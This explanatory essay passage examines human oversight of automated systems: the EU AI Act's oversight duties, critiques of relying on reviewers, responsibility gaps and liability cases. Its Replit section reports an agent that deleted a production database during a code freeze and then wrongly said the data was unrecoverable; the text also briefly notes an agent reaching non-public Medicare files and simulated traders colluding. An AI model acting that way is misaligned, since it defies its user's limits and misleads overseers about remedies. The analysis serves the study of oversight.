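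Developers seem to want something similar. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, they were asked what would make them grant agents more autonomy, and 59% of the answers mentioned agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. One developer wanted to decide what the agent could access or delete "without having to supervise every action". The 39% rejection rate for plans also suggests that people use their judgement when a request is worth reading.

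The difficulty is deciding when an agent has earned more freedom. Its approval rate won't do, since people approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. A clean record is better evidence but can still be too short. If an agent has carried out $n$ irreversible actions without causing harm, the highest failure rate consistent with that record, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

$$\frac{3}{n}=\frac{3}{600}=0.5\%$$

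An agent that takes 50 actions a day could still cause harm every four days on average, even after 600 harmless actions. This estimate also assumes that future tasks resemble past ones. Zhu and Cai propose looking beyond an agent's record and giving it wider powers only where evidence shows that its authority is bounded, that someone will detect failures and that recovery is safe. They also warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

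Mitchell and colleagues also recommend bounded permissions and reviews of finished batches, so the two sides agree on much of the practice. They disagree about how well a person will decide when rarely consulted. She will be less tired than someone who answers a hundred requests a day, but she will know less about what the agent has been doing. No experiment cited on either side compares the two arrangements over months of work.

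### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit. He had told it not to change code without permission, according to AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) adds that he had told the agent to show him all proposed changes first. He had also declared a freeze on changes.

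Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that on the ninth day of the project he discovered the agent had deleted the live database. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

Lemkin was nominally in the loop, since no change was supposed to happen without his consent. But the freeze was only an instruction to a language model, like the "make no mistakes" given to Lobstar Wilde, and Replit's software did not enforce it.

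The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored and that it had "panicked", which is not a reliable explanation of why a language model produced a command. Lemkin at first seemed to believe that the data was lost, although The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes. The software writer Jack Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and got the data back. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, Lemkin had the causal power to undo the damage but nearly didn't use it, because he was relying on the agent to tell him which remedies existed.

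He could at least start looking for a remedy as soon as he noticed the loss. In June 2026, by contrast, an OpenAI agent reached non-public files of Australia's Medicare health scheme, and the company did not find out for weeks.

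## What the law requires of the overseer and who answers for the harm

Jason Lemkin got his database back, so nobody had to settle who should pay for its loss, but a fatal crash can't be reversed. Lawmakers can require companies to make human oversight possible before anything goes wrong, and courts and regulators can decide afterwards who must answer for the harm. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets unusually detailed requirements for making oversight possible.

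### What the provider must build

Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. The provider is whoever develops such a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is whoever uses it professionally. If a bank buys scoring software, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The aim is to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists these requirements, which include risk management, data governance, accuracy and cybersecurity. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer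 to carry out, or do both.

The system must enable the overseer to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Most of the examples in the table come from systems that Article 14 does not cover, but they show what each ability means in practice.

| What the overseer must be able to do | A case where this was missing or not enough |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and detect faults | Knight's staff saw large positions but could not tell where they came from |
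| Remain aware of automation bias | Trained doctors still did worse with flawed advice from a language model |
| Interpret the output correctly | A Citigroup trader misread a field that displayed −58,000,000 |
| Disregard, override or reverse an output | Nobody could take back the tokens that Lobstar Wilde gave away |
| Stop the system in a safe state | A humanoid robot falls if an emergency stop cuts its power |

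Awareness of automation bias is a low standard, since someone can know about the bias and still have it. A provider might argue that a warning on the screen is enough. A regulator could cite the word "effectively" to disagree, but Article 14 does not specify what share of errors an overseer should catch.

Meeting the requirement for a safe state takes more than providing a stop button. For a driverless taxi, stopping in its lane and pulling over can both be dangerous, so the provider has to work out which state is safe in each situation.

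Article 14 generally allows an overseer to be on the loop. It requires prior approval only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

### What the deployer must do

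The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A bank meets the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law, but it must still assign competent overseers.

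These duties cover much of what Sterz and colleagues call causal power and epistemic access. Neither article specifies how much time a reviewer needs for each case. A qualified doctor who signs a denial every 1.2 seconds has competence and authority, so a regulator would have to argue that she lacks "necessary support", or that nobody can oversee decisions effectively at that speed.

Both articles put their duties on the provider or deployer. Neither makes the assigned person liable for an error she misses.

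### When Article 14 applies, and to which systems

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly. For example, a company that starts selling a credit-scoring model in November 2027 could keep selling the same model for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

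The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current annexes. Few of the systems in the earlier cases fall directly under Article 14.

| System | Place in the Act | Does Article 14 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scores | Annex III | Yes, from 2 December 2027 |
| Mammogram software | Annex I, Section A | Usually, from 2 August 2028 |
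| Cars and driverless taxis | Annex I, Section B | Not directly |
| Factory robots | Annex I, Section B | Not directly |
| Social media feeds | No entry | No |
| Trading programs | No entry | No |
| Coding agents | No entry | Not unless built for a listed use |

*Annex I* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the EU's medical-device laws in Section A. A diagnostic program is high-risk if those laws require an outside body to assess it, which they usually do. But the European Commission can limit how Article 14 applies to a product if that product's safety law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify where those limits apply.

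Only a few provisions of the Act apply to products listed in Section B, and Article 14 is not one of them. Vehicles were on the list from the start, and the 2026 amendment added machinery. The Commission must now write matching requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A factory robot that uses AI for safety should therefore end up with similar oversight rules under a different law.

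Annex III includes systems intended to influence how people vote. A feed designed to hold attention has a different purpose, even though Gauthier and colleagues found that X's feed shifted some political opinions. The annex also covers risk assessment and pricing in health insurance, but a private insurer's software for refusing claims does neither, so a European version of Cigna's PxDx would probably fall outside it. The Digital Services Act covers feeds, MiFID II covers trading, and Article 22 of the GDPR can apply to automated refusals of any kind.

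### Green's case against relying on overseers

The strongest criticism of such rules, Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), predates the final Act. It surveys 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Others stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and the strictest require meaningful human involvement. Washington State, for example, lets its agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

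His first objection is that most research suggests people cannot reliably perform any of the kinds of oversight these policies intend. His second is that if such oversight does not work but lawmakers treat it as a safeguard, it makes a faulty system acceptable. The agency and the software's seller can then blame errors on a low-ranking employee.

Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they use it. He does not conclude that governments should ban algorithms or let them decide alone. An agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm suits the decision, and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. It would then publish this justification and wait for public review and approval. If a system violates fundamental rights, adding a human reviewer would not make it acceptable.

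Evidence from medicine and software suggests that whether Green's first objection holds depends on the task. In Anthropic's test, 86% of people approved a dangerous command. In MASAI, radiologists rejected many of the software's warnings and still found more cancers than pairs of colleagues reading without it. This variation supports Green's proposal, since nobody can predict from a job description whether oversight will work. MASAI comes close to the kind of evidence he asks for, although it did not measure automation bias.

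The weakness of his proposal is that a written justification can also become a formality. Knight reviewed its own controls and confirmed that they worked, but did not notice that one was missing. Public review brings in outsiders, but they would need enough access and expertise to notice what an agency had left out.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, accepts much of this diagnosis but tries to improve the human check. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines assumptions it considers too optimistic, including the assumption that a system will hand over control when it meets an unusual case. Waymo's cars show the problem, because a car that does not recognise a construction zone has nothing to trigger a request for help.

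Another assumption is that overseers have authority. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

The EDPS also proposes a "presumption of automation by default". If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it decided alone and add effective oversight. This resembles the CJEU's reasoning about lenders that draw strongly on a credit score, although the EDPS says it is not interpreting the law. The presumption would also remove one incentive to appoint token reviewers, since having someone sign off would no longer change how an organisation had to treat its system.

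### Is an imperfect check better than none?

One reply to Green is that an unreliable check can still be useful. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Crootof and colleagues (2023) that even a person who can only stop a process has a crucial safety role. The Citigroup trader's late cancellation, for example, may have prevented billions of dollars in further sales. But Crootof and colleagues also warn, in a passage the EDPS quotes, that a system that combines people and software badly can give "the worst of both worlds", with slow, biased people and inflexible software.

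Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Suppose officials working without software make 150 wrong decisions in 10,000. New software makes 300, and a reviewer catches a fifth of them, so 240 remain. The reviewer has protected 60 people compared with the software alone, but 90 more people receive a wrong decision than under the old procedure.

The reply answers Green's first objection better than his second. The reviewer is worth having if the agency would have bought the software anyway, but the requirement has made things worse if the agency could buy it only because the law accepted a reviewer as a safeguard.

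### The responsibility gap and the crumple zone

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that we can fairly hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if she knows enough about it and can control it. A machine that keeps learning may behave in ways that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted, even in principle. If it then causes harm, there may be nobody we can fairly blame.

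The simulated traders of Dou and colleagues learned to collude although nobody had told them to. If such programs reduced other investors' profits in a real market, their owners could truthfully say they had neither intended nor noticed the harm.

Madeleine Clare Elish worries about the opposite error, in which blame falls on an operator who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the person nearest an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash, except that this person shields the technology and the company behind it instead of a driver. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

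Matthias fears that nobody will be blameworthy, while Elish fears that people will blame the wrong person. Both can be right about the same accident, because an institution that cannot find anyone clearly responsible may blame the person nearest to the accident.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven try to prevent both errors by setting two conditions for "meaningful human control" (*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, 2018). The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the facts and human reasons that matter in the situation. The second, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

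A light curtain around a robot can satisfy both conditions with nobody watching. It responds to the reason that matters, a person's safety, and the engineer who calculated its distance from the robot understands what it does and can answer for it. If the former employees described Cigna's denials accurately, the denials fail the tracking condition even though a doctor signed them, because nothing in the patient's file could change the result.

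Tracking does not specify whose reasons a system should respond to. PxDx responded well to Cigna's wish to avoid paying for tests it considered unnecessary. Calling this a failure of control requires first deciding that a patient's medical need should outweigh the insurer's costs, or at least that her health plan promised it would.

### Those who deny the gap

Some philosophers think Matthias asks for too much foresight. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a park doesn't know whom it will bite, but she can be held responsible for letting it loose. Similarly, a company that releases a machine it cannot predict has chosen to take that risk.

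In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard argues that responsibility takes several forms, including having to give reasons for one's actions. A machine's unpredictability may rule out one form but not the others. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs questions whether responsibility gaps would be a serious problem even if they existed.

The dog argument works best when the risk was large and known. It is weaker if a careful company tested its system for years and a freak error then killed someone. The risk was perhaps reasonable, and blaming the company as if it had been reckless seems unfair. Legal liability does not always require moral fault, so the law can still protect victims by making the company pay, even if that does not give them someone to blame.

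### Three ways to include a person

Chiodo and colleagues ask how a system's design affects blame. They borrow the idea of an "oracle machine" from computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. A question counts as "real" only if the person's answer can change which results are possible in some way other than stopping the process.

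Let $x$ be the input, $M$ the machine's work, $H$ the person's contribution and $y$ the result. In simplified notation, the three arrangements are:

$$\text{Monitoring: } y=M(x)\ \text{or nothing}$$

$$\text{Endpoint action: } y=H(M(x))$$

$$\text{Involved interaction: } y=H(M_2(H(M_1(x))))$$

In "trivial monitoring", the person can only let the process run or stop it. In an "endpoint action", the person answers one real question from the machine at the end, and that answer is the result. In an "involved interaction", the person answers more than one question, perhaps without a fixed limit, and the machine uses the answers as it continues.

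A route planner can work in all three ways. It can offer a driver one route to accept or reject, offer several and let her choose, or plan the trip with her through a series of questions. In theory, one choice from a list could replace 20 yes-or-no questions, but the list would need up to $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$ routes. Chiodo and colleagues use this example to show that two designs can be mathematically similar but very different for the person using them.

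Chiodo and colleagues classify oversight differently from Baum and Laux. If a process needs a person's signature, Baum and Laux count the signer as in the loop. Chiodo and colleagues call this monitoring if the signer can only accept or stop the result, because she adds nothing to it.

### What each arrangement implies for blame

When a person monitors a system or takes an endpoint action, investigators can easily identify whether she chose to use the system and what she did with its output. They learn much less about how the system reached that output. She is therefore easy to blame, even if she had no way to judge the output.

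Repeated interaction reverses this. Each question reveals something about what the machine is doing, so the process is easier to explain. But the person's answers affect the machine's next steps, which affect her next answers, so it becomes hard to say whose contribution caused the harm. Chiodo and colleagues regard this trade-off between explanation and responsibility as unavoidable.

They still prefer repeated interaction, and argue that the law should require more of it. In their view, the endpoint action in the SCHUFA case had become monitoring, because lenders nearly always followed the score. More questions along the way could have kept lenders making the decision themselves.

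Evidence from coding agents is less encouraging. A developer who answers a hundred permission requests has many chances to change the result, but Anthropic's testers refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that frequent interaction can hide superficial engagement. A law that requires a minimum number of questions could make the problem worse.

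They suggest that courts look at British asbestos litigation when nobody can separate the contributions. Some workers developed mesothelioma, a deadly cancer, after several employers had exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could prove whose fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords divided liability according to each employer's share of the exposure. If damages were £200,000, an employer responsible for 60% of the exposure would pay £120,000 and one responsible for 40% would pay £80,000.

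Parliament reversed that division for mesothelioma within months. A victim can now recover the full sum from any one responsible employer, which can then seek contributions from the others. This protects victims better when one employer has gone bankrupt. Applied to AI, the same rule would also spare victims from having to prove how much the operator and the software each contributed. But a court would still have trouble dividing the damages between the defendants, because influence in an exchange between a person and a program is harder to measure than years of exposure.

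### Who was blamed and who paid

The table compares eight cases from cars, factories, finance and insurance. "On the loop" and "in the loop" describe the position of the person nearest the system.

| Case | Nearest person | Who received the blame | Who paid or faced punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Vasquez, on the loop | Vasquez mainly; the NTSB also cited Uber, Herzberg and Arizona | Vasquez received three years' probation; Uber settled with the family |
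| Tesla, Key Largo | McGee, on the loop | 67% McGee, 33% Tesla | McGee settled; Tesla owes $242.6 million but has appealed |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Nobody in the car | Cruise | Cruise lost its driverless permits and paid $500,000 over a false report |
| Ajin, Alabama | Workers and supervisors inside the cell | Ajin | Ajin owed a $500,000 fine, $1 million to Elsea's estate and over $1.3 million in penalties |
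| Knight Capital | Technical staff, on the loop | Knight | Knight paid $12 million and lost over $460 million in trading |
| Citigroup | Trader, in the loop, then on the loop | Citigroup | Citigroup paid £61.6 million in fines and lost $48 million in trading |
| Cigna | Medical directors, in the loop | Patients blame Cigna; no verdict | No court has ordered payment |
| Bankr | No person in the approval step | Experts and victims disagree about the cause | Bankr promised to repay users |

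Elish's theory fits Tempe best. Vasquez is the only individual in the table with a criminal conviction, and prosecutors did not charge Uber, which had removed her colleague and disabled Volvo's emergency braking. Chiodo and colleagues write that both civil and criminal liability fell on her. Uber's settlement with Herzberg's family complicates that claim, although a settlement is not a finding of liability.

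The theory fits the financial cases badly. The Knight technician who missed a server and the Citigroup trader who mistyped an order were easy to identify, but regulators fined their firms. At Ajin, supervisors entered the cell without hanging their locks, and the company pleaded guilty.

Duties that existed before each accident explain this pattern better than closeness to the machine does. The SEC's Market Access Rule made Knight responsible for controlling its orders, and workplace safety law made Ajin responsible for its lockout procedure. In Arizona, Vasquez was behind the wheel and so had a driver's long-standing duty to watch the road. Vasquez would have had that duty even under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act.

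Eight cases chosen because they are well documented cannot prove a general rule. They also cover only public penalties. A trader or technician may have lost a job or a bonus without any regulator recording it, and that loss would count as blame under Elish's theory.

Matthias's responsibility gap is harder to find in the table's cases. Knight's and Citigroup's programs followed fixed rules, and Uber's engineers had deliberately added the one-second pause, so investigators could trace these harms to people's choices. These cases don't refute Matthias's argument, which concerns machines that learn unpredictable behaviour, but they do suggest that companies will sometimes blame a machine's complexity for ordinary management failures.

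Knight also shows how a firm can be legally responsible for harm when no one person may be morally responsible for it. Before the market opened, apparently nobody at the firm understood that an old function was still live on the eighth server. The tracing condition seems to fail because no one person understood what the system could do. The SEC did not need to find someone who did, because the rule required the firm as a whole to have adequate controls.

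None of the eight cases tests what Chiodo and colleagues predict about repeated interaction. The most likely test is a dispute over an AI agent that exchanged hundreds of messages with its user before causing a loss. The user will have approved some steps, ignored others and changed her instructions. The developer's logs will record her approvals but not whether she understood what she was approving.
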